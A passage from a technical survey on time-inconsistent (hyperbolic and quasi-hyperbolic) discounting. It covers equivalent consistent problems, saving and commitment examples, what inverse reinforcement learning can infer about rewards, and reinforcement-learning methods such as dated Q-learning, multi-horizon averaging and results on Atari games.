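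Suppose that the problem has an end date and that we already know an equilibrium. Let Qₜ(s,a) be the value to the date-t self of taking action a in state s, given that all later selves follow the equilibrium. Let Vₜ(s) be the largest of these values, which is what the self gets in equilibrium. Now define a new reward:

Kₜ(s,a) = Qₜ(s,a) − Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

An ordinary agent that receives these rewards and doesn't discount chooses as the date-t self does at every date t. If its values at the next date are Vₜ₊₁, it values action a in state s at Kₜ(s,a) plus the expected value of Vₜ₊₁, which equals Qₜ(s,a). It therefore makes the same choice as the date-t self and gets the value Vₜ(s). The result for every date follows by induction backwards from the end date.

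This applies to the earlier example, in which a single reward is worth 5, 9, 16 or 30 if collected at date 0, 1, 2 or 3, and every self of the sophisticated hyperbolic agent with k = 1 collects it immediately.

| Date | Reward for collecting | Value of waiting to the current self | Equilibrium value at the next date | New reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
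| 2 | 16 | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| 3 | 30 | – | – | – |

The ordinary agent receives the original reward when it collects and a penalty each time it waits. Collecting at dates 0, 1, 2 and 3 is worth 5, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 to it, so it also collects the 5 at date 0.

The two agents must rank some plans differently, by the earlier impossibility argument. The hyperbolic agent's date-0 self values waiting for the 30 at 7.5 and would like to wait, whereas the ordinary agent values this plan at only 2.5. The construction preserves the value of each single departure from the equilibrium, but not the value of plans that later selves would abandon.

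The fees also depend on the options available later. Suppose a new rule prevents the agent from collecting at date 2. The date-1 self can now rely on getting the 30, which is worth 10 to it, so it no longer takes the 9. The date-0 self values the 30 at 7.5, so it waits too. An ordinary agent with the old fees would still take the 5. To match the new behaviour, we would have to reduce the fees at dates 0 and 1 from 4.5 and 8 to 2.5 and 5, and we can find these numbers only by solving for the new equilibrium.

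No choice of fixed rewards can solve this problem. As in Lattimore and Hutter's counterexample, removing an option that follows waiting can't make waiting more attractive to an ordinary agent, but it can for the sophisticated agent, whose date-2 self would have taken that option.

Björk and colleagues describe their result as "mostly of theoretical interest", because we need the equilibrium before we can state the equivalent problem. If there are several equilibria, each produces its own ordinary problem, and the construction gives no reason to prefer one. It also doesn't prove that an equilibrium exists. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo note that most general results for continuous time start from a sufficiently smooth solution to a system of equations and prove that it gives an equilibrium.

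The construction is uninformative even when the original agent is consistent. For an agent that discounts exponentially at a rate r and has no end date, the new reward is the original reward minus rV(x), where V(x) is the agent's value in state x. An undiscounted problem with this reward has the correct solution, but we have to know V to write the reward down.

### An investor who dislikes variance

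In one of Björk and colleagues' examples, the equivalent problem has a useful interpretation. An investor divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, and wants to maximise

expected final wealth − (c/2) × variance of final wealth,

where c measures how much the investor dislikes variance. These preferences are inconsistent without any discounting. From date 0, the investor dislikes any spread around the final wealth expected at that date. After a large gain, a later self measures the spread around a new, higher expectation and no longer cares how far the gain has moved it from the old one.

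Suppose the safe asset pays no interest and the risky asset has a constant expected return m and a constant volatility σ. In equilibrium, the investor always holds the same amount in the risky asset, m/(cσ²). With m = 4 per cent, σ = 20 per cent and c = 0.001 per euro, this is 1,000 euros.

The equivalent ordinary investor pays a continuous charge at the rate (cσ²/2)u², where u is the amount in the risky asset, and doesn't care about the variance of final wealth. The gain from holding u is m·u, so the best choice is again u = m/(cσ²).

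Whether this reward carries over to a new market depends on how we write it. Suppose the volatility doubles to 40 per cent. If the charge keeps the old value of σ², the ordinary investor still holds 1,000 euros, while the original investor would cut the holding to 250 euros. But σ²u² is also the rate at which the variance of wealth builds up, so we can instead charge for fluctuations in wealth. The charge then adjusts to the new volatility, and the two investors agree again.

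This works because, when m and σ are constant and there is no interest, fluctuations in wealth are the same as fluctuations in expected final wealth. If the expected return depends on the current stock price, a price change also alters the investor's expected later earnings. The correct penalty is then on fluctuations in expected final wealth. These depend on the strategy that later selves will follow, so the equilibrium must be known before the penalty can be calculated.

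### Equal values without equal behaviour

Harris and Laibson (2013), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, found an equivalent problem that doesn't have to be built from the equilibrium. They adapted quasi-hyperbolic discounting to continuous time. Each self has a "present" of random length, discounts at a constant rate r, and also multiplies the value of everything after its present by β. When the present ends, a new self takes over. The instantaneous-gratification model is the limit in which each present lasts only an instant.

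In the main application, a consumer receives a constant labour income, invests savings in a risky asset and cannot borrow. The consumer's utility from spending, u(c), has constant relative risk aversion ρ. When ρ = 1, u(c) is the logarithm of c. A consumer with a higher ρ has a stronger wish to keep spending steady.

An exponential consumer with some wealth spends up to the point where one more euro of spending adds as much utility as one more euro of wealth. The Harris and Laibson consumer multiplies the benefit of extra wealth by β first, and so spends more. They compare this consumer with an exponential one who has the same income, assets and long-run discount rate r but a different utility function. At positive wealth it is

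û(c) = (ψ/β) u(c/ψ) − (1−ψ)/β, where ψ = 1 − (1−β)/ρ.

At zero wealth, the function follows the same curve at low spending and then continues along a straight line. The model assumes that 1−β is less than ρ, which keeps ψ positive, and that wealth does not grow so fast that lifetime utility becomes infinite.

Under these conditions, the two consumers have the same value function. The exponential consumer solves an ordinary optimisation problem, which has only one value function, so the inconsistent consumer must have exactly one equilibrium in which spending depends only on current wealth. This result was useful because Per Krusell and Anthony Smith had shown that quasi-hyperbolic saving problems in discrete time can have many such equilibria.

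At any positive level of wealth, however, the exponential consumer spends only ψ times as much as the inconsistent one. With β = 0.7 and logarithmic utility, ψ is also 0.7. The exponential consumer makes better use of the same wealth, so û must be lower than u for the two values to be equal.

Logarithmic utility without labour income shows how large this handicap is. The exponential consumer spends wealth at the rate r per year, and the inconsistent consumer spends it at the faster rate r/β. The formula for û reduces to

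û(c) = ln c − ln β − (1−β)/β,

which for β = 0.7 is ln c − 0.072. The present bias therefore does as much damage to long-run utility as a permanent cut in spending of about 7 per cent.

This equivalence is more informative than the general one because û depends only on β, ρ and labour income. We can write û down before solving anything, and it stays the same if the asset's return or volatility changes. But the equivalence matches the two consumers' values, not their actions, so an observer could tell them apart by their spending.

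The limit also approximates a short but finite present well. With a long-run discount rate of 5 per cent, β = 2/3 and logarithmic utility, Harris and Laibson calculate that the consumer spends 7.50 per cent of wealth per year if the present lasts an instant, and 7.48 per cent if it lasts a month on average.

### A saver who looks exponential

With logarithmic utility, one can also match behaviour exactly without knowing the equilibrium. Phelps and Pollak used a saving problem of this general kind in 1968, with successive generations instead of successive selves.

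A person starts with wealth w, spends c and invests the rest, which grows by a factor R before the next date. The person has no other income. The utility of spending is ln c at every date, and the person discounts quasi-hyperbolically by delay, with weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on.

Suppose that every later self will spend some fixed share of its wealth. Spending at each later date is then a fixed multiple of what the current self leaves, w − c. Taking logarithms turns these multiples into added constants, which don't affect the current self's choice. It therefore maximises

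ln c + (βδ + βδ² + βδ³ + …) ln(w−c) = ln c + [βδ/(1−δ)] ln(w−c).

At the best choice, a small increase in c adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second, so 1/c = [βδ/(1−δ)]/(w−c). Solving for the share of wealth spent gives

c/w = (1−δ)/(1−δ+βδ).

This share is the same for every self, as we supposed, so it is an equilibrium. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, it is 0.05/0.715, or 7.0 per cent.

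An exponential saver with a constant factor g spends the share 1−g. The two savers behave identically if

g = βδ/(1−δ+βδ),

which is 0.930 in this case. The match holds at every level of wealth and for any returns, including random ones, because R only contributes another added constant. Harris and Laibson cite work by Robert Barro from 1999 and Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) for other cases in which an inconsistent and a consistent consumer follow the same policy.

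A naive saver also spends 7.0 per cent, despite expecting to spend only 5 per cent from the next date onwards, because the expected share is another constant that drops out of the calculation. A precommitted saver spends 7.0 per cent at date 0 and 5 per cent at every later date. Observers watching for many years could identify the precommitted saver, but the naive, sophisticated and exponential savers would have identical spending records.

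The same argument works for any delay-only schedule whose weights have a finite sum. The share is

c/w = 1/[d(0) + d(1) + d(2) + …],

so a saver without an end date reveals only the total of the weights. For the schedule (1+t)⁻², the total is about 1.64. A saver with this schedule spends 61 per cent of wealth at every date, just like an exponential saver with a factor of 0.39.

### Why the match depends on logarithmic utility

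With other utility functions, we may have to change the matching discount factor when returns change. Harris and Laibson give a formula for spending in continuous time without labour income. Let m = μ − ρσ²/2, where μ is the asset's expected return and σ its volatility. In their instantaneous-gratification model, the consumer spends wealth at the rate

[r − (1−ρ)m]/[ρ − (1−β)].

Setting β to 1 gives the rate for an exponential consumer. When ρ = 1, the formula does not depend on returns, so an exponential consumer with discount rate r/β behaves the same as the inconsistent consumer in every market.

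With ρ = 2, the discount rate at which an exponential consumer spends the same as the inconsistent one depends on returns. For example, with β = 2/3, r = 5 per cent, σ = 17 per cent and an expected return of 6 per cent, the inconsistent consumer spends about 4.9 per cent of wealth per year, as does an exponential consumer with a discount rate of 6.6 per cent. If the expected return rises to 8 per cent, the inconsistent consumer spends 6.1 per cent, and the matching discount rate rises to 7.0 per cent. An observer could tell the two consumers apart only by seeing both markets and already knowing ρ.

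Another test is possible when consumers earn labour income and face a borrowing limit. Harris and Laibson show that if the expected return is low enough, the inconsistent consumer's spending drops suddenly when their savings run out. An exponential consumer with the usual utility function anticipates the borrowing limit and cuts spending gradually, without a sudden drop, while each self of the inconsistent consumer leaves part of the adjustment to later selves.

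### Paying for commitment

Even with logarithmic utility, the sophisticated saver and the exponential saver respond differently to an offer of commitment. Suppose that at date 0 someone offers them an account that limits spending to 5 per cent of wealth at every later date.

The sophisticated saver would pay up to 6.1 per cent of their wealth for this account. Seen from date 0, the weights for dates 1, 2, 3 and so on fall by the constant factor 0.95, so the date-0 self wants the later selves to spend 1 − 0.95, or 5 per cent, of wealth at each date. Without the account, they will spend 7.0 per cent. The account would raise the date-0 self's discounted utility by about 0.90. Losing a fraction f of current wealth lowers that utility by −14.3 ln(1−f), because the weights add up to 14.3, and this loss is about 0.90 when f is 6.1 per cent.

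The exponential saver with a factor of 0.930 would pay nothing for the account. At date 0, this saver wants to spend 7.0 per cent at every date, and will do so without the account. The account would prevent that, so the saver would accept it only if compensated. More generally, an ordinary agent never gains from a device that only removes later options.

Two descriptions that fit the same spending record can support opposite conclusions about whether the person saves too little. A law that immediately and permanently limited spending to 5 per cent would make the exponential saver worse off but help the sophisticated saver, whose current self would accept the limit on its own spending in order to restrain all later selves. The law would be worth about 5.7 per cent of current wealth to that current self.

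However, a saver who refuses to pay may still be inconsistent. The naive saver expects to spend 5 per cent from the next date without any help, so the account seems worthless to them. Conversely, a consistent saver might pay to lock up their savings to avoid requests for money from relatives. We would need to rule out such effects on other people before attributing the payment to a conflict between selves.

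### Inferring the discount schedule

If utility may change with the date, we cannot identify even an exponential discount factor from the saver's record. A share of 7.0 per cent fits a factor of 0.930 with constant utility, but it also fits a factor of 0.95 if the utility from the same spending falls by 2.1 per cent at each date. We cannot tell which description is correct from choices made from date 0, as was also the case when we exchanged one schedule for another earlier.

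Assuming that utility stays constant removes this freedom, but the infinite-horizon saver showed that it may not be enough. A known end date would help. If n dates remain after the present one, a sophisticated saver with logarithmic utility and no wish to leave a bequest spends the share

1/[d(0) + d(1) + … + d(n)].

Björk and colleagues derive a continuous-time version of this rule, in which the consumer also values wealth left at the end. The two savers with identical records over an infinite horizon now behave differently:

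| Dates remaining after the present | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 | Exponential, factor 0.930 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 43.5% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| No end date | 7.0% | 7.0% |

We can even calculate the weights from the shares. For the quasi-hyperbolic saver, dividing 1 by the shares in the first three rows gives 1, 1.665 and 2.297. The differences between successive numbers, 0.665 and 0.632, are the weights βδ and βδ². This calculation requires knowing that utility is logarithmic and does not change as the end approaches.

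### Inferring the rewards

Computer scientists usually use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer assumes a discount function and tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate studied how much an observer can learn about those rewards when the agent does not discount exponentially.

They assume that the observer already knows the environment, the discount function and the agent's complete policy, so a shortage of data is not the difficulty. There are finitely many states and actions, every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and the rewards do not depend on the date. The agent chooses somewhat randomly, with better actions more likely. In state s, it takes action a with a probability proportional to

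e^(ηQ(s,a)),

where a larger η means fewer mistakes. There are three versions of Q, for precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents. For a precommitted agent, Q also depends on the date. The sophisticated version assumes that later selves will choose only their best actions, although the agent in fact makes occasional mistakes.

In this model, one can infer from the probabilities how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is overall, because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if their Q-values differ by an amount Φ(s) that depends only on the state. They also prove that, for any reward function and any choice of Φ, one can construct another reward function whose Q-values differ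 from the original's by Φ by working backwards from the end of the episode.

The gym shows why this can matter. Suppose that the agent is sophisticated and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. We can reduce the benefit of exercise from 30 to 2 and the effort from 16 to 2:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefit | Exercising at date 1, hyperbolic | Exercising at date 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
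| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | −1 | 11 |
| Alternative rewards | −1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The hyperbolic agent values exercising at −1 in both cases, since −16 + 30/2 and −2 + 2/2 both equal −1. The sophisticated agent expects to go home at date 1, so buying is also worth −1 in both cases. With η = 1, it buys with probability 27 per cent and, if it has a membership, exercises with the same probability. Because it behaves the same way in both cases, no amount of observation in this environment could show which rewards are real.

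Now suppose the observer wants to use the inferred rewards to advise the agent, and thinks that good advice should discount exponentially with γ = 0.9. Under the original rewards, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise. Under the alternative rewards, it is to go home immediately. (For a naive agent, we would also have to change the reward for buying from −1 to 1, because under the alternative rewards the agent no longer plans to exercise.)

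Skalse and Abate prove two general results about this problem. The first applies to environments they call non-trivial, where the agent's action can affect the probability of moving to at least one state other than the terminal one. Nearly all environments are non-trivial. In any such environment, if the agent's weight d(1) differs from γ, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ.

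The first result does not apply when d(1) equals γ. For example, the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 has d(1) = 1/2, so the result does not cover advice based on γ = 1/2. A weaker result still holds in such cases. If two discount functions differ at any delay that is possible with the given number of states, the same ambiguity arises in at least one environment. Both results also cover predictions of how a precommitted, naive or sophisticated agent would behave under a different discount function.

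The ambiguity also arises with exponential discounting. Suppose we observe an exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.9. If we lower the benefit from 30 to 2 and raise the reward for exercising from −16 to 9.2, exercising is still worth 11, so the optimal policy does not change. But with γ = 0.5, exercising is worth −1 under the first set of rewards and 10.2 under the second. Trouble therefore arises whenever we infer rewards with one discount function and use them with another, even if both are exponential. We can avoid this for an exponential agent by keeping its discount factor, but we may not want to keep an inconsistent agent's discount function, because that would copy its mistakes.

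An observer who keeps the hyperbolic schedule still cannot always tell whether the sophisticated agent would want to commit itself to exercising. Valued from date 0, the precommitted plan to buy and exercise is worth 1 under the original rewards and −1.33 under the alternative ones. The two general theorems do not cover this case because they require two different discount functions.

These results limit what an observer can learn from behaviour alone. An observer who knew from other evidence that the benefit was worth at least 20 could rule out the alternative rewards in the table. The ambiguity does not matter if the aim is only to imitate the agent in the same environment, since both reward functions produce the same policy.

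### Evidence that would settle the question

One solution is to watch the same agent in several environments. Skalse and Abate cite work by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch from 2021 on using this method for exponential agents. It would also work for the hyperbolic gym member. Suppose that the benefit sometimes arrives two steps after exercising instead of one. Let e be the reward for exercising and b the benefit. If η is known, the frequency of exercise in the two environments gives the equations

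e + b/2 = −1 and e + b/3 = −6.

Subtracting the second from the first gives b/6 = 5, so b is 30 and e is −16. Under the alternative rewards, the second value would have been −1.33, and the member would have exercised much more often.

This calculation assumes we know the discount function. If we don't, we can offer a prize of known value for exercising and vary only the delay before we pay it. For a member who chooses according to the formula above, the prize raises the log odds of exercising by η times its value times d(u), where u is the delay. Dividing the rise for a delayed prize by the rise for an immediate one gives d(u), so we don't need to know η. The prize must be worth the same whenever it arrives, because otherwise we could again replace the discount function with date-dependent rewards.

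Economists who study repeated choices between a few options have reached similar conclusions. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that, in a standard model with exponential discounting, the data determine the utilities of the options only after the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of unobserved influences, and the utility of one reference option. They also showed that researchers can infer the discount factor with a suitable exclusion restriction, which is roughly something that changes what people can expect later without changing the rewards of their current options. The delayed prize has a similar role in the gym.

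Both approaches need an outside assumption to separate rewards from discounting. Magnac and Thesmar asked what choice data can identify, while Skalse and Abate also asked whether the remaining ambiguity would change advice or predictions based on the inferred rewards.

To find out whether the gym member is consistent, we would also have to repeat the offers later, as Halevy did with his students. Forecasts would also help distinguish the savers. The exponential saver correctly predicts that next year's spending will be 7.0 per cent of wealth. The naive saver predicts 5 per cent but spends 7.0 per cent. The sophisticated saver also correctly predicts 7.0 per cent, but would pay to commit to spending less.

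## Learning a policy under non-exponential discounting

The methods described so far assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without them and has to find a good policy by trying actions and observing the results. Adding the date to the state is still correct in this setting, but the agent learns less from each experience, because what it learns in a state at one date no longer automatically applies to the same state at another.

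### What the date costs a learner

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a), each for the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Chen and Allen adapt it to changing discount factors by keeping a separate table for each date. After the agent takes action a in state s at date t, receives r and arrives in s′, it updates one entry:

Qₜ(s,a) ← Qₜ(s,a) + α[r + γₜ maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁(s′,a′) − Qₜ(s,a)]

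The step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Chen and Allen prove that, with a finite horizon, the estimates converge to the values given by backward induction. For this to hold, the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state it can reach at every date.

That last condition takes a lot of experience to meet. In a grid of 24 cells with four possible moves, an ordinary table has 96 entries, while the dated tables for 200 dates have 19,200. An episode reaches each date only once, so the agent needs at least 96 episodes to try every move in every cell at a given date. With an ordinary table, it could in principle try them all within one episode.

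Learning takes less data and memory when the discount function has few distinct remaining schedules. If the environment doesn't change and has no deadline, a quasi-hyperbolic agent that judges everything from date 0 needs only two tables, one for date 0 and one for all later dates, and can pool nearly all its experience in the second. The hyperbolic agent can't pool experience across dates without some approximation, because its remaining schedule never repeats.

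### Large rewards are a problem for networks, not tables

The rescaled-reward version multiplies the reward at date t by mₜ = D(t)/γᵗ, which can become enormous. With separate tables for each date, this does no harm. The update contains the constant factor γ, and

γ · mₜ₊₁/mₜ = D(t+1)/D(t) = γₜ.

If both versions start with zeros and use the same experience and step sizes, then after every update each entry in the rescaled table equals mₜ times the corresponding entry in the other table. The highest-valued action in each state is therefore always the same in both tables.

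Rescaling the rewards causes problems when one neural network estimates the values for all dates. Training usually adjusts the network to reduce a measure of its total error, and large values can dominate that total. For the schedule 1/(1+t) and γ = 0.9, the multiplier at date 100 is about 373, so with squared error, a mistake at date 100 counts about 139,000 times as much as an equivalent mistake at date 0. Programs that learn to play video games often clip rewards to a narrow range to keep training stable, but clipping after the rescaling would remove most of the discount schedule. Leaving the rewards unscaled and using the factors γₜ is safer.

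Chen and Allen note that the memory needed for tables grows in proportion to the horizon, whether the date is part of the state or a separate index. A network that receives the date as an input can need less memory, because it can generalise across similar dates. The network that Moghimi and colleagues used for Atari video games processes the date with 64 extra units. Connecting these to the next layer takes about 33,000 weights, compared with 1.6 million for the visual information. But such a network may generalise wrongly where the best action changes abruptly between dates.

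### A grid with changing winds

Chen and Allen tested their table-based methods on a grid with 8 columns and 3 rows. A robot has to get from one corner to the opposite one, and each move costs about 10, with some random noise. In columns 5, 6 and 7, winds blow the robot two, three and four cells to the left before it can move. Each column is calm only at certain dates, which repeat every six steps:

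| Column | Calm when the date, divided by 6, leaves a remainder of |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 7 | 5 |

To get across, the robot must be in column 5 at a date such as 6, stay in column 6 from date 7 to date 10, and pass through column 7 at date 11. The quickest route takes 12 moves, compared with 9 without wind. Column 6 has only three cells and the robot must spend four dates there, so a deterministic rule that depends only on the current cell can never get it across. Such a rule would either move the robot on too early or keep it in the column until the wind returned.

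Ordinary Q-learning failed in this environment, while the dated versions found optimal routes under several reward and discount settings. They also worked when some discount factors were above 1, though the value estimates varied more. The winds alone are enough to explain the failure of ordinary Q-learning, because it would have needed the date under any discount function. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning with dated tables can work, but it doesn't measure how much harder non-exponential discounting makes learning.

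The grid also shows that how the date is encoded matters for a network. The remainder after dividing the date by 6 would be a much more useful input than the date itself, because the network would not have to discover the repeating pattern. A smooth hyperbolic schedule has no such pattern, so the plain date is more likely to suffice.

### Averaging over many discount factors

In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues proposed a way to use hyperbolic discounting without giving the network the date. Their paper, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, relies on the fact that a hyperbolic schedule is an average of exponential ones. For k = 1, all factors between 0 and 1 have equal weight:

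1/(1+t) = ∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ.

The agent learns action values for a range of constant discount factors, averages them, and takes the action with the highest average.

For a fixed policy, this average exactly equals the policy's hyperbolic value whenever the values are finite, because the discount factor used for evaluation doesn't change the rewards or their probabilities. Averaging the values therefore averages only the weights on those rewards.

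The average is generally wrong if each discount factor has its own best policy. In the gym example, exercising after buying the membership is worth 30γ − 16 for a constant factor γ. Factors above 8/15 favour exercising, and lower ones favour going home. Averaging the best value of buying over all the factors gives

−1 + ∫₀¹ γ · max(0, 30γ − 16) dγ ≈ 1.76.

But buying and exercising has a hyperbolic value of 1, buying and going home has a value of −1, and no policy has a value of 1.76. The average is higher because it combines the value of exercising under the discount factors that favour it with the value of going home under the others, although the agent can do only one of these.

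This overestimate can change what the agent does. If the membership costs 2.5 instead of 1, buying and exercising is worth −0.5 from date 0, so the agent should go home at once. But the averaged value of buying is still about 0.26, so the agent buys. In general, averaging the best values for each discount factor gives a result at least as high as the best average value of any single policy, and the two are equal only if one policy is best for essentially all the factors.

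The agent also doesn't follow the plan that was best from date 0. After the purchase, it again gives all discount factors equal weight, so exercising is worth the average of 30γ − 16, which is −1, and it goes home. Because it uses the same weights at every date, it restarts the hyperbolic schedule each time and so discounts by delay.

We could remove only the overestimate by evaluating the same later actions under every factor, namely the ones the agent will actually take. Since the agent will go home at date 1, buying is then worth −1, and the agent doesn't buy. If learning settles on a policy this way, that policy is sophisticated, because each action is best for the current self given what later selves do. But learning may never settle, because a deterministic stationary equilibrium may not exist, as with the gym member who could exercise once, on any date.

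Better knowledge of the environment would not stop an agent from re-evaluating. In the experiment by Lamont and colleagues, a simulated agent with a correct model of its environment still broke its plans 200 times.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* criticises the averaging method because its fixed policy cannot represent preference reversals. Moghimi and colleagues agree, and give the example of an agent that prefers $1 at date 0 to $1.10 at date 1, but prefers $1.10 at date 366 to $1 at date 365. The criticism is right for an agent that judges both offers from date 0, because it needs to know the date to act on these preferences. But behavioural economists usually study reversals in which a person changes their mind as a reward approaches, and an agent that re-evaluates its options at every date changes its mind in the same way.

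### The correction in continuous time

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* instead makes the value function depend on time. At time t, its agent weights a reward at time τ by S(τ)/S(t), where S is the discount function. This is the consistent kernel described earlier.

To get the equation for the best value V(x,t), consider a short interval Δt. The agent collects reward at the rate R, and the discount factor over the interval is about 1 − λ(t)Δt, where λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t) is the hazard rate. If the chosen action a makes the state x move at the rate f, the value changes at the rate V_t + V_x f, where the subscripts mark derivatives. Putting these together and letting Δt shrink to zero gives

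λ(t)V(x,t) = maxₐ [R + V_t + V_x f].

Random motion adds a term with the second derivative of V. If discounting is exponential, the environment doesn't change and there is no end date, then λ is constant and V_t is zero. The result is the standard Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation.

We can check the new term, V_t, with a reward rate that is always 1 and the discount schedule (1+t)⁻². The value at time t is 1 + t and the hazard rate is 2/(1+t), so the left side is 2. On the right, R and V_t are each 1, so the two sides match only when V_t is included.

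A neural network approximates V. The algorithm samples states and times at random, computes the network's derivatives, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. This method needs a model of the environment because f appears in the equation. The paper demonstrates the method on two simulated problems and also uses it to estimate the parameters of a discount function from an agent's decisions.

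### Letting the weights change with the date

Moghimi and colleagues keep the idea of learning values for several constant factors but correct the weights. If factor γᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, its weight at date t is

wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼγⱼᵗ.

Each factor's weight shrinks at its own rate, so the agent becomes more patient. This is the rule that Pitis used to make an agent with several objectives consistent. In the gym example, a factor's weight at date 1 is proportional to γ, and exercising is worth

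∫₀¹ 2γ(30γ − 16) dγ = 4.

A consistent agent with the schedule 1/(1+t) should assign this value, so the agent exercises. The network takes the date as an input, and its updates use the same next action for every discount factor. Sharing the action also avoids the overestimate that comes from giving each factor its own best policy.

A limited number of discount factors can only approximate the hyperbolic schedule. Moghimi and colleagues examined this in a small grid where an agent chooses among six targets with different delays and risks, using hyperbolic discounting and three attitudes to risk. The approximation found the best target for one attitude with three discount factors, for two attitudes with six factors, and for all three with ten.

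They also used an investment problem to test a version of their method that works directly with the full schedule. An investor starts with 100 and can buy one goal for 100 halfway through, or another for 150 at the end. In one setting with 30 periods, the later goal was worth twice as much. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, the learned policy bought the early goal in 27.5 per cent of simulations and the late one in 69.8 per cent. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 0.05, the figures were 43.8 and 58.7 per cent.

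Moghimi and colleagues conclude that exponential discounting fails to capture the investor's preference reversals. Their experiment doesn't establish this for a risk-neutral investor. It has only two reward dates, so such an investor's best policy depends only on the ratio of the two dates' discount weights. The late goal has 70 per cent of the early goal's weight under the hyperbolic schedule and 86 per cent under exponential discounting with a factor of 0.99. An exponential factor of about 0.977 would also give 70 per cent, and so the same best policy.

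### The Atari experiments

The largest test used 50 Atari games. Moghimi and colleagues left out five particularly difficult ones, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents with ten discount factors and k = 0.05 trained on each game for 10 million decisions (40 million frames), a fifth of the usual amount. Each agent trained three times per game, with different random seeds.

The agent with date-dependent weights outscored the version with fixed weights in 39 of the 50 games. Its score was higher by 39.9 per cent on average, and the median gain was 18.1 per cent. The appendix adds three more comparisons:

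| Comparison agent | Receives the date? | Games in which date-dependent weights did better | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights, with the date | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten factors, acts on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One constant factor, 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test of the weights, because both agents have the same information. The mean gain there is 15.7 per cent. If the agents were equally good and the games independent, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The weights therefore probably help, but the median gain is less than half as large as when only one agent knows the date.

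The last two rows don't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting. Neither exponential agent received the date, and information about time can help whatever the discount function. Fabio Pardo and colleagues found in 2018 that adding the date to the state improved existing algorithms in tasks with a time limit. There is no comparison with an agent that receives the date, learns ten sets of values and acts on the set for the largest discount factor. Learning several sets of values is probably useful in itself, because it makes the network represent more about the game. The agent that learned ten sets but acted on only one beat the agent with a single factor in 30 games, with a median gain of 9.6 per cent.

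The scores are totals of clipped game rewards, apparently without discounting, so a more patient agent may score higher because it looks further ahead. With the experiment's settings, the largest discount factor is about 0.9985, and I calculate that its share of the weight rises from 1 per cent at the start of a game to about 46 per cent after 1,000 decisions. The agent with fixed weights never becomes more patient. Part of the gain may therefore come from a longer horizon, which an agent could have without a hyperbolic schedule.

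The ten factors also match the schedule only roughly at long delays. After 1,000 decisions, a hyperbolic weight with k = 0.05 is about 0.020, but the approximate weight is about 0.005. However, using ten factors instead of one added less than 5 per cent to the training time.

### Choosing actions without a value function

Ko and Huh's method does not use the Bellman equation, so it also applies to agents that disagree with their later selves. It works in continuous time and has two stages.

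A neural network first learns a rough policy that depends on state and time. The program simulates many runs, adds up their discounted rewards, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total. It then adjusts the weights to increase the total.

To choose an action in state x at time t, the program next simulates many runs from that point under the rough policy. It discounts them with D(t,·), the schedule of the self that is deciding. It then calculates how much the total would change if x were slightly different. The average over the runs, λ, is the marginal value of the state, known in control theory as the costate. Finally, the program picks the action that maximises

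immediate reward rate + λ × the rate at which the action moves the state,

with a further term if the action affects the amount of randomness. For example, suppose that moving the state at the rate a costs a² and that λ is 4. The agent maximises −a² + 4a, so it chooses a = 2.

This rule comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle. The method is meant to find the optimal policy when the kernel is multiplicative, and otherwise an equilibrium among the selves, which is the policy of the sophisticated agent in the earlier sections, not the precommitted one. Ko and Huh prove that the final actions are close to the correct ones if the rough policy nearly satisfies the maximum principle and the remaining calculations are accurate. The guarantee is local, and weak when the rough policy is poor.

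The method was tested on three five-dimensional problems with known reference solutions. In the first, a randomly moving object must be steered to a target under survival discounting. In the second, an investor who discounts hyperbolically by delay decides how much to consume and how much to invest. In the third, a resource is consumed while k changes over time. The table gives the average errors in the learned actions. The scales differ between problems, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

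| Method | Steering, β₀ = 0.2 | Investor's consumption | Resource, k changing linearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.268 |
| Network fitted to the value equation | 1.11 | 0.067 | 0.264 |
| Network fitted to backward equations | 0.195 | 0.064 | 1.29 |
| Ko and Huh, first stage only | 0.038 | 0.232 | 0.115 |
| Ko and Huh, both stages | 0.0145 | 0.0035 | 0.0064 |

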